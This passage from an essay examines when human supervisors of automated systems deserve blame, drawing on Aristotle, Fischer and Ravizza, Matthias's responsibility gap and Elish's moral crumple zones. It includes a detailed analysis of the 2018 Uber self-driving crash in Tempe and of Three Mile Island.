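In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counted acts as involuntary if they come from force or ignorance. An act is forced when its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. The monitor is in a similar position if the stop valve has jammed, because the town would have received the same water however closely she watched the screen.

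John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out an influential modern account of control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, summarise. What they call *guidance control* has two parts:

- The process by which the person decides must respond to reasons. Given a strong reason to act, she would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. A phobia or a powerful drug can prevent this.
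- The process must be her own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them, and she needs proper evidence for both beliefs. Brainwashing can prevent this.

Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still owns the result, because she knowingly chose a random method.

A person can have guidance control even if she could not have brought about a different outcome. If the monitor had deliberately raised the dose herself, she would be to blame even if the software was about to raise it anyway. But supervisors mostly fail by not acting. Fischer and Ravizza held, in an early version of their theory, that a person is responsible for an omission only if she could have done otherwise. Whiteley (1992) examined that version in a thesis.

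Suppose the monitor sees the amber figure and goes back to her film, not knowing that the valve has jammed. On that early view, she is not to blame for the illness, since she could not have prevented it. But she neglected her duty to try, and her employer can fairly criticise her for that.

### Did she know, or should she have known?

Aristotle excuses people who act in ignorance of particular facts, such as what they are doing, to whom or with what. His examples include a man who thinks his spear has a button on its point, and one who sets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. Not knowing that it is wrong to hurt people is no excuse. Mode confusion is ignorance of a particular fact. The pilot at Bangalore apparently did not know which descent mode he had activated. The monitor has the same excuse if her screen stayed green all night because it took its reading from the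 sensor that failed.

Aristotle did not excuse people who were ignorant through carelessness, because they could have taken care. Suppose the figure did turn amber, but the monitor was doing a crossword and did not look up for 20 minutes. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when such ignorance is culpable. Volitionists blame her only if she was aware that she ought to check and did not. Attributionists blame her if she failed to check because she cared too little about the people drinking the water. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that the volitionist view relies on too narrow an idea of control, and bases his own account on the person's capacities.

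These views lead to different judgments when the monitor cares about the town but forgets to look. A volitionist would probably excuse her, while someone who judges her by her capacities might not, since she had the training and eyesight to notice. Without settling the dispute, an investigator can collect the facts it depends on: what her employer told her to check and how often, whether she remembered the instruction that night, and whether she could have followed it.

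Judging whether a supervisor should have known something also requires comparing them with other people in the job. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, most of the pilots left out a step needed to abandon a take-off. When most trained people don't know something, the fault probably lies in the training. Faas and colleagues add that overseers need to know where their responsibility ends, partly so that nobody can scapegoat them.

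### Was it reasonable to ask this of her?

A person can have control and knowledge and still face a demand that few people could meet. Aristotle discussed a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do that for its own sake, but the captain acts voluntarily and sensibly, because it saves the crew. Aristotle allowed pardon for someone who does wrong under pressure that no human being could withstand, though he thought some acts were inexcusable under any pressure.

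Suppose the monitor understands the amber figure, but her manager has dismissed the last two people who stopped the plant for a false alarm. If she is sure the water is dangerous, fear for her job does not excuse leaving the plant running, because most people would risk their jobs to avoid poisoning a town. If amber has been a false alarm 19 times out of 20, a conscientious person might wait five minutes for a second reading. In that case, the manager has made the right action harder and should share the blame if the monitor waits too long.

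Difficulty can also reduce blame without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* cite Björnsson, who argues that how blameworthy people are depends partly on how hard it was for them to show proper moral concern.

An investigator should use evidence, not guesswork, to judge what an ordinary person could manage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for psychological and social evidence on whether drivers are, in practice, able and motivated to do what the rules expect of them. In the monitor's case, the investigator should find out how other people perform the same task alone at four in the morning.

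### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

If the monitor was asleep, she could neither notice the figure nor respond to it, but she may be to blame for having fallen asleep. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that a person who does not meet the conditions for responsibility when she acts can still be responsible for the act if she met them at a suitable earlier time.

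The usual example is a drunk driver who can no longer drive safely but chose to drink knowing he would drive. Aristotle mentioned laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk. He compared such cases to throwing a stone, because the thrower cannot call the stone back but could have chosen not to throw it.

Blame can be traced to an earlier choice only if the person made it freely and could foresee roughly where it might lead. If the monitor took a sleeping pill before her shift because she was bored, the blame traces back to that decision, but not if she took a new allergy tablet whose label did not mention drowsiness.

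The requirement of foresight is harder to meet than it looks. Manuel Vargas argued that in many apparent cases of tracing, the person could not have known at the earlier time what the choice would lead to. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, offers two replies and considers the problem much less serious than Vargas does. Whichever of them is right, an investigator has to name the earlier choice and show what the person knew when she made it, rather than say only that she should have come to work fit for duty.

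Supervisors may also have a duty to inspect their post before they accept it. Van den Hoven argued that a pilot should check whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he could have checked but did not, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he can be blamed for the collision because he skipped the check. But a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and they may be to blame instead if they failed in their duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must not make the check unduly difficult.

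### When the job produces the lapse

Now suppose the monitor took no pill. She is on her sixth night shift in a row, nothing has happened for five hours, and she nods off. Her employer set the rota and refused her request for a second person. An investigator can still trace the lapse to an earlier free choice, but the employer made that choice.

The monitor chose the job knowing that night work is tiring, but that choice is too remote to justify much blame. Everyone who has held the post made the same choice, including those who were never on duty when the software failed. Aristotle thought that careless people are responsible for their carelessness because they formed the habit through what they repeatedly did. But the job itself produces the habit of automation complacency, and the monitor didn't choose the machine or how many hours she spent watching it.

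A lapse is also weak evidence of carelessness if careful people often lapse too, as Mackworth's experiment suggests they do. Suppose, using invented rates, that careful monitors miss one warning in four, careless ones miss three in four, and 100 of every 1,000 monitors are careless. If all 1,000 face one warning each, 225 careful monitors and 75 careless ones will miss it, so someone who missed it is three times as likely to be careful as careless. If the warning were so clear that careful monitors missed only one in 100, while careless ones still missed three in four, only nine careful monitors would miss it, and about 89 percent of those who did would be careless. An investigator who doesn't know how often careful people miss a warning therefore cannot infer much from one person's failure to notice it.

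A predictable lapse is not always excusable. If the monitor had noticed herself nodding off all week, and her employer had an on-call colleague she could ring without penalty, she had a reason to take a precaution and a way to do it. She may then be to blame for not ringing, though less than someone who planned to sleep through the shift.

### When nobody could have predicted the machine

So far, blame has usually fallen on the monitor or her employer. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to blame.

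He began with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device behaves and passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator accepts responsibility by using the device as specified. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician steering a Mars vehicle by radio loses it down a hole in a sandstorm.

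A learning machine upsets this division. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives itself into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle learned the fatal lesson on Mars. His argument runs as follows:

1. With newer programming methods, programmers lose the ability to check exactly what a machine will do.
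2. Its behaviour depends increasingly on what it meets in use.
3. To adapt, it has to keep learning while it works, so it will make mistakes while it works.
4. People often cannot supervise it, because it has information they lack, acts too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It would be unjust, he concluded, to hold people responsible for what these machines do, and traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill the gap.

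Matthias's argument is weakest on how much a person must be able to predict to be blamed. He dismissed statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular one will. But people can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, just as a drunk driver can without knowing whom he will hit. If the waterworks' managers bought dosing software knowing that it would sometimes overdose the water, and relied on one tired person to catch it, they could deserve blame without being able to predict which night it would happen. Matthias himself accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warning of its dangers. His argument is strongest when everyone took reasonable care and the machine failed in a way that none of them had reason to expect.

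### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven responded to the worry about responsibility gaps with a standard for designing systems. Campaigners and diplomats were already demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons but had not agreed on what it meant. The two philosophers adapted guidance control to cover people and machines together, and proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

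The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those were different. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave correct answers while tracking the wrong thing, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The dosing software has the same flaw if it follows only a sensor reading, because a broken sensor's reading no longer shows whether the water is safe.

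They also require that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for it. They call this the *tracing condition*, but it must be met in advance, whereas tracing in the earlier sense means looking back for a past choice.

The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the engineer who installed the chlorine sensor knows that it drifts, but thinks catching the drift is the monitor's job. The monitor knows that she will have to answer for the water, but believes the sensor is reliable. Neither of them meets the condition, even though together they have both kinds of understanding.

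On this account, a responsible person does not have to be present when the machine acts or predict everything it does. The standard does not guarantee that somebody will be culpable after every accident, because a system can fail to meet it. A system that meets it is not necessarily good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war may have meaningful control of it, and is more to blame as a result.

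Researchers also disagree about whose reasons the machine should track. Veluwenkamp argued that they must be reasons that count in favour of an action, not whatever motivates the user. Some of those reasons apply to everybody, such as the reason not to poison a town, so knowing that a machine tracks them does not reveal who should answer for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that people's roles determine who should answer for the machine. The manager of a waterworks, unlike a passer-by, has a duty to protect the water.

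### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. The examples below apply their four gaps to the waterworks, assuming a public authority runs it.

| Gap | What is missing | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
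| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions to each other | The monitor cannot tell a sick neighbour why she trusted the reading |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain decisions to the public | The authority cannot explain the dosing because a supplier keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineer thinks only about saving chlorine |

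Learning machines are only one cause of gaps in culpability. Large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because many people each contribute a little to an outcome. Closing one gap can leave the others open. If engineers work out after a week exactly why the software overdosed the water, the authority can explain the accident, but the monitor still could not have understood it in 12 minutes.

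Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's point that a gap in culpability, where people want to punish someone but find nobody who deserves it, may lead them to look for a scapegoat. This puts a supervisor at risk, because the person who was present is the easiest to find. For the 2018 Uber crash, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci look beyond the safety operator to the company and the Arizona authorities who allowed the tests.

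### Doubts about the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes *deflationists*, philosophers who think the gap is nothing to worry about because existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. Designers still have to design carefully and employers still have to staff their plants properly, whether or not the software learns. This argument is convincing for most versions of the waterworks case, in which somebody chose the rota, the sensor or the silent amber figure.

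Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who accept that no one will be to blame for some accidents but deny that this is new or wrong. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that. They argue that society can accept the same of AI if engineers make failures as rare as technology allows and keep the risk low for each person affected, not just on average.

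Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable. But they object that people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care for AI, whereas engineers have an established idea of it for bridges. They also object to letting technical experts set the acceptable failure rate, because experts may honestly believe they did enough when a well-informed outsider would disagree. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion.

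Another reply is that anyone who accepts a role accepts its risks. Matthias's account of ordinary machines includes a version of this argument, in which the operator takes on responsibility by switching the machine on, and a person who tosses a coin cannot blame the coin. Baum and colleagues likewise regard accepting some luck as part of holding any role.

The reply is persuasive when the person knew the risks, could have refused them and had some power to reduce them. A consultant whom the waterworks pays well to certify the software, and who can refuse to sign, has accepted much of the risk. The monitor, however, may not have learned until after the accident that she was the last safeguard. Even if she had agreed to that role in writing, she would still have had no way to free the jammed valve. Accepting a role can oblige someone to explain what happened, but it doesn't give them the control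 they need to be fairly blamed.

### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues apply that distinction between explaining an outcome and being blamed for it to people who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves. In their example, a research leader lets an agent manage her correspondence. Each meeting it declines is reasonable to decline on its own, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of the agent, so they want her to set its goals, its limits and when it should consult her beforehand, then inspect the pattern of its actions and revise her instructions. If nobody can properly oversee a system this way, she has a duty not to deploy it.

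When harm occurs within the scope of her role, she owes the students an answer even if she did nothing wrong. The paper calls this *strict moral answerability*, following work by Kiener. She might justify what happened by showing that the agent's choices were right, or excuse it by admitting a flaw in her instructions that she could not reasonably have spotted. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame.

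David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid at the time. Kiener replies that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. This reply works for the research leader, who decides what the agent may do and can change it every week. It works much less well for the monitor, who did not choose the software, the alarm or the rota. By the same reasoning, the people who chose them owe the town a fuller answer than the monitor does, though she still owes an honest account of what she saw and did.

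Several parties can be answerable for the same outcome. Baum and colleagues write that responsibility is "not a pie", so an employer's full responsibility for the rota does not reduce the software company's responsibility for the sensor. Any money owed does have to be divided, but they treat that as a separate question.

People also sometimes take responsibility for harm they did not culpably cause. *The Accountability Horizon* cites Goetze, who bases a form of vicarious responsibility on people's moral entanglement with what a system does. On that basis, the software company's director might apologise to the town and pay for treatment without admitting negligence. Her apology means less if she makes it on behalf of an employee, by announcing that the company "accepts that its monitor failed".

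Victims can be compensated without anyone being found at fault. Matthias noted that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and lawyers have proposed no-fault schemes for harm caused by AI. Such a scheme would pay the 40 people quickly and remove one motive for proving that the monitor was careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that victims would not learn who was responsible, that the scheme would not prevent the next accident, and that a rich company may pay and carry on as before. The waterworks would still have to repair the sensor and add a second person to the night shift.

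## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash, judged step by step

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over when necessary, was alone in the car, in the driver's seat. The car recorded the system's decisions and filmed Vasquez's face, so an investigator can check who had authority, what she knew and whether she had time to act, and then judge whether she deserves blame.

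### The last six seconds

The car was driving itself at close to the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit on a lit street with no crosswalk. The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
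|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; system assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
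| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; judges a collision imminent and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because she has steered | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. Sperling (2018) reports in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* that, according to the Tempe police, she looked up half a second before impact, but that was still too late to prevent the crash.

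The system detected Herzberg early but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and started its prediction again. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from the movements of an object it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

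### What Uber had already decided

Uber had programmed the system to do nothing for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking too abruptly. The delay gave the system time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision. If it could only make the impact less severe, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

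The system also could not increase its braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Even without the delay, it could have slowed the car by only about 8 mph in the 1.2 seconds left. To save Herzberg, it would have had to recognise the danger earlier or brake much more sharply.

The Volvo came with a collision warning and emergency braking system that might have alerted the driver and braked, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation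 assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but a British track test that recreated the crash also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

In autumn 2017, Uber also removed the second operator, who had sat in the passenger seat and recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. It gave that job to the driver, who used a tablet on the dashboard. Uber told investigators that the tablet made the work simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), though Uber denies that cost was a factor. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to do her job, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she looked away for other reasons.

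A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the video. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that operators broke the rule, but it checked too rarely to tell how many did.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained operators and frequent damage to the cars. In February, he wrote, a car was damaged "nearly every other day" (Fortune, 2018). According to Wired, he asked the company to put the second operator back. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations had those duties but no background in safety management.

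When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had solved the radar problem, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes show that Uber had alternatives, although it now tested at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms are easier to tolerate.

### Who held authority over what

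The table separates the driving from the decisions that Uber made beforehand. The "Answered" column records what happened after the crash.

| Function | Executes | Can change or stop it | Has the information | Has the duty | Answered | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and control speed | System | Operator | Operator, if watching | Operator | Operator | Yes |
| Recognise people and predict their paths | System | Uber, between trips; operator can only take over | System; operator has only her view of the road | Uber, with the operator as backup | Operator | Yes |
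| Brake in an emergency | Operator; system within its limits | Operator | Operator from the road, with no alert until 0.2 seconds | Operator | Operator | Yes |
| Choose the emergency braking design | Uber | Uber | Uber | Uber | Uber, by settlement | No |
| Decide how many people ride in the car | Uber | Uber | Uber | Uber | Uber, by settlement | No |
| Check that operators watch the road | Uber, rarely | Uber | Uber, from cabin video | Uber | Uber, by settlement | No |

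Vasquez had the authority she needed, because she could take over immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. Whether she also had control depends on what she knew and how much time she had.

The last three rows have no mark, but they matter because Uber's choices there removed the protections that would have helped if the operator failed in the first three. An auditor who looked only for marks would miss this. Auditors should also ask which rows depend on the same person. In this car, a failure to recognise a pedestrian, a failure to brake and a lapse in supervision all left Herzberg relying on Vasquez.

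### Did she understand what the system was doing?

Vasquez had switched the system on and knew it was driving, so mode confusion does not explain this crash. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included practice with dummies that stepped into the road. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor.

Vasquez could not have predicted the system's next action, though. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not that the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg or that it had started its one-second delay. A supervisor who relied on the system for a warning would have been misled. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and three seconds later she took control. That may have encouraged her to expect another warning.

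But an operator who saw a person walking into the car's path could brake without knowing how the software had classified that person. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so the hazard was familiar. The important question is whether Vasquez would have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching the road.

### Would an attentive driver have had time?

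At a steady 45 mph (20.1 metres a second), a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared, she needs 59 metres to stop, 30 before braking and 29 while braking.

| Driver begins to respond when | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect Herzberg, at 5.6 seconds | 113 m | Stops 54 m short |
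| The car leaves a bend, at 3.9 seconds | 74 m | Stops 15 m short |
| The system judges a collision imminent, at 1.2 seconds | 24 m | Hits her before braking begins |

The 74 metres is the NTSB's figure, and the other distances assume a steady speed. A warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for almost any driver, but one at 5.6 seconds would have been early enough even for someone who took three seconds to respond, as Vasquez had earlier in the trip. But a car that sounded an alarm whenever it detected an object would sound it constantly, so the system had to identify which objects were dangerous.

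The first row is also unfair to a human driver because radar can detect something that a person has not noticed. At 5.6 seconds, the car was finishing a bend under a road bridge, and drivers in a bend do not usually look outside their own lane. The NTSB therefore gave more weight to the moment when the car reached the straight. The car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so a driver could have waited up to 1.9 seconds from there, or 3.5 seconds from the first detection, and still stopped. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. According to Wired, Tempe police calculated that the operator could have stopped more than 42 feet (13 metres) short, and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

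These conclusions depend on when Herzberg became visible. Four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car spotted a colleague dressed like her from 637 feet (194 metres) away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. In the car's video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the site found it much brighter than the recording. If a driver could not have seen her until two seconds before impact, under the assumptions above the driver would have braked for only the last half-second and hit her at about 36 mph.

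In *Death By Uber 4*, Green thinks most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg because of the low light, her dark clothes and bicycle, and the unlikely place where she was crossing. He concludes that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". That is too strong, since the streetlights lit Herzberg's path and nothing blocked the view. But there was little room to stop. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to respond from the end of the bend would need 79 metres to stop at the braking rate in the table, and would hit Herzberg at a little under 20 mph. At the car's full braking capacity, the driver would just stop in time. The 2.72-second average in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis would leave slightly too little room even at full braking, although that average includes drivers who were busy with other tasks.

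In most of Volvo's simulations, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear, so a driver did not have to stop completely to save her. The evidence therefore supports the NTSB's cautious "likely" better than the certainty of either the police or Green.

### Did she deserve the blame?

The evidence against Vasquez begins before the car entered public roads at about 9:19 p.m. Hulu's records show her account streaming a talent show, *The Voice*, from 9:16 until 9:59, a minute after the crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. On the previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She knew that Uber banned phones, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

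The evidence that she was watching the show is strong but indirect, since the phone was out of the camera's view. She told the NTSB in 2018 that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's log shows she had not touched it. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her right knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they are right, the way Uber communicated with its operators is partly to blame, though she would still have looked away from the road for about five seconds at 45 mph.

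However, the NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said people are very poor at monitoring automation. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Wired describes another operator, in Pittsburgh, who photographed something at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. The video showed him still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember. In a 2013 Google trial, some employees typed, curled their eyelashes or slept on the motorway, and Google abandoned the trial within weeks.

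These examples suggest that occasional glances at a phone are a predictable result of the job, but streaming a show is harder to excuse. Months of uneventful laps may explain why it felt safe, but boredom that night cannot explain why she started the show before the car reached the road. If the NTSB is right about the phone, she is to blame for freely choosing to do something obviously dangerous. Flavio Beltran, an operator whom Uber had dismissed for photographing a plane's trail, told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his. Former colleagues may have reasons to distance themselves from her, but he is right about the difference between the two cases.

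Vasquez therefore seems blameworthy for neglecting her duty. Whether she is also blameworthy for Herzberg's death depends partly on the evidence about visibility, because on the stricter view of omissions she is to blame only if she could have prevented it. An investigator who accepts the NTSB's judgment that she likely could have can hold her responsible for the death, but with less confidence than for the neglect.

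None of this reduces Uber's blame. Its managers had months to act, without the time pressure of a car moving at 20 metres a second. They knew that operators used phones, so they could foresee that one would eventually look away. Turning off a safety system to avoid interference was defensible as a technical decision, but it was much less defensible to do so while also delaying the replacement system's braking, removing the second operator and leaving the video unwatched.

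### Why the Board named her first

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. Signs in the central reservation told pedestrians not to cross there, but a brick design looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

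Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion astonishing, because the Board explained that people cannot reliably do this job and then named the person doing it as the cause. He suspects that the Board chose the event closest in time to the crash as the cause. If so, he argues, it applied that rule inconsistently, because Herzberg's crossing and the system's failure were just as close. He cites a review that found the NTSB had named a human cause in 26 of 27 accidents.

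Green's criticism of the ranking is persuasive. "Probable cause" sounds like a verdict on who mattered most, and the Board gave no reason why a distracted operator should rank above the company that had left her as the only safeguard. Newsday's report of the court hearing turned the phrase into "the main cause". But the NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Green's case is weaker where he says that Vasquez could expect a timely request to take over, as in a Level 3 car. Uber's instructions required her to watch the road throughout and keep her hands near the wheel, with or without such a request.

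Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, added a statement that fits the evidence better than the ranking does. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and described Uber, as well as Vasquez, as complacent, because the company had removed the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

Regulators had left much to the company. Arizona required no application to test a self-driving car with a person inside, and federal safety reports were voluntary. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that the federal government usually regulates vehicles while states regulate drivers, but that this division may not suit test cars because it may be unclear who controls them. The NTSB recommended that both levels of government require and assess safety plans, including how companies keep operators attentive.

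### What happened in court

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days of the crash, and later with her parents and son. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the local office had a potential conflict of interest, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Fortune (2019) reports that she advised the police to investigate Vasquez further. KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that she asked in her letter for expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen that night, and that her decision did not rule out charges against individual managers or employees. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, warned in Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* that the letter did not exonerate Uber or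 put its conduct beyond criticism.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Elish has used the case to illustrate the moral crumple zone.

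The three-year probation term would have ended in July 2026 if it ran in full. The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour after she completed probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide which phone she was looking at or whether a driver watching the road would have seen Herzberg in time.

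## Recognising when the nearest person takes blame for the system

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company that had designed her job. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that folds in a crash and absorbs the force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

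A moral crumple zone can form without anyone lying or intending to shift blame, whereas in scapegoating somebody usually picks the victim. Elish's example is the US certification of autopilots, under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers the pilot and the autopilot working together. If a crash results from how they interacted, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. The same will happen to the next pilot unless the standard changes.

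### Three Mile Island in the reports and in the headlines

Elish took the events from official reports and published histories, rather than reinvestigating the accidents, and compared them with press coverage. One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Some of the backup pipes were useless because workers had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nobody had noticed.

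The operators faced many alarms at once, and no instrument directly showed how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the pumps that the automation had started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May was headlined "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". According to its first paragraph, the operators had unintentionally made the accident much worse because they did not know the reactor's state. Their ignorance is an excuse under the knowledge condition, but the headline presents their error as a fault. Readers had to reach the end of the story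 to learn that the plant's design made it especially hard to control.

The coverage also left out decisions that others had made earlier. The filters in the clogged pipe had been giving trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Workers had cut corners when testing the valves because they had been told to save time and money. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the industry's valve maintenance was under-regulated.

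Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. The presidential commission that investigated it described problems throughout the system, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without "human failures". This may well be true, but the accident might also have been minor if the relief valve had closed, or if the control room had displayed the water level. Even if the outcome depended on the operators, it may have depended just as much on the people who chose the valve and the instruments.

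Elish found that US coverage of Air France 447 put the facts in a similar order. CNN's story began with the pilots' failure to react, and explained only in its second half that Airbus had known the airspeed sensors were icing over and was already replacing them.

### The Therac-25, where the manufacturer took the blame

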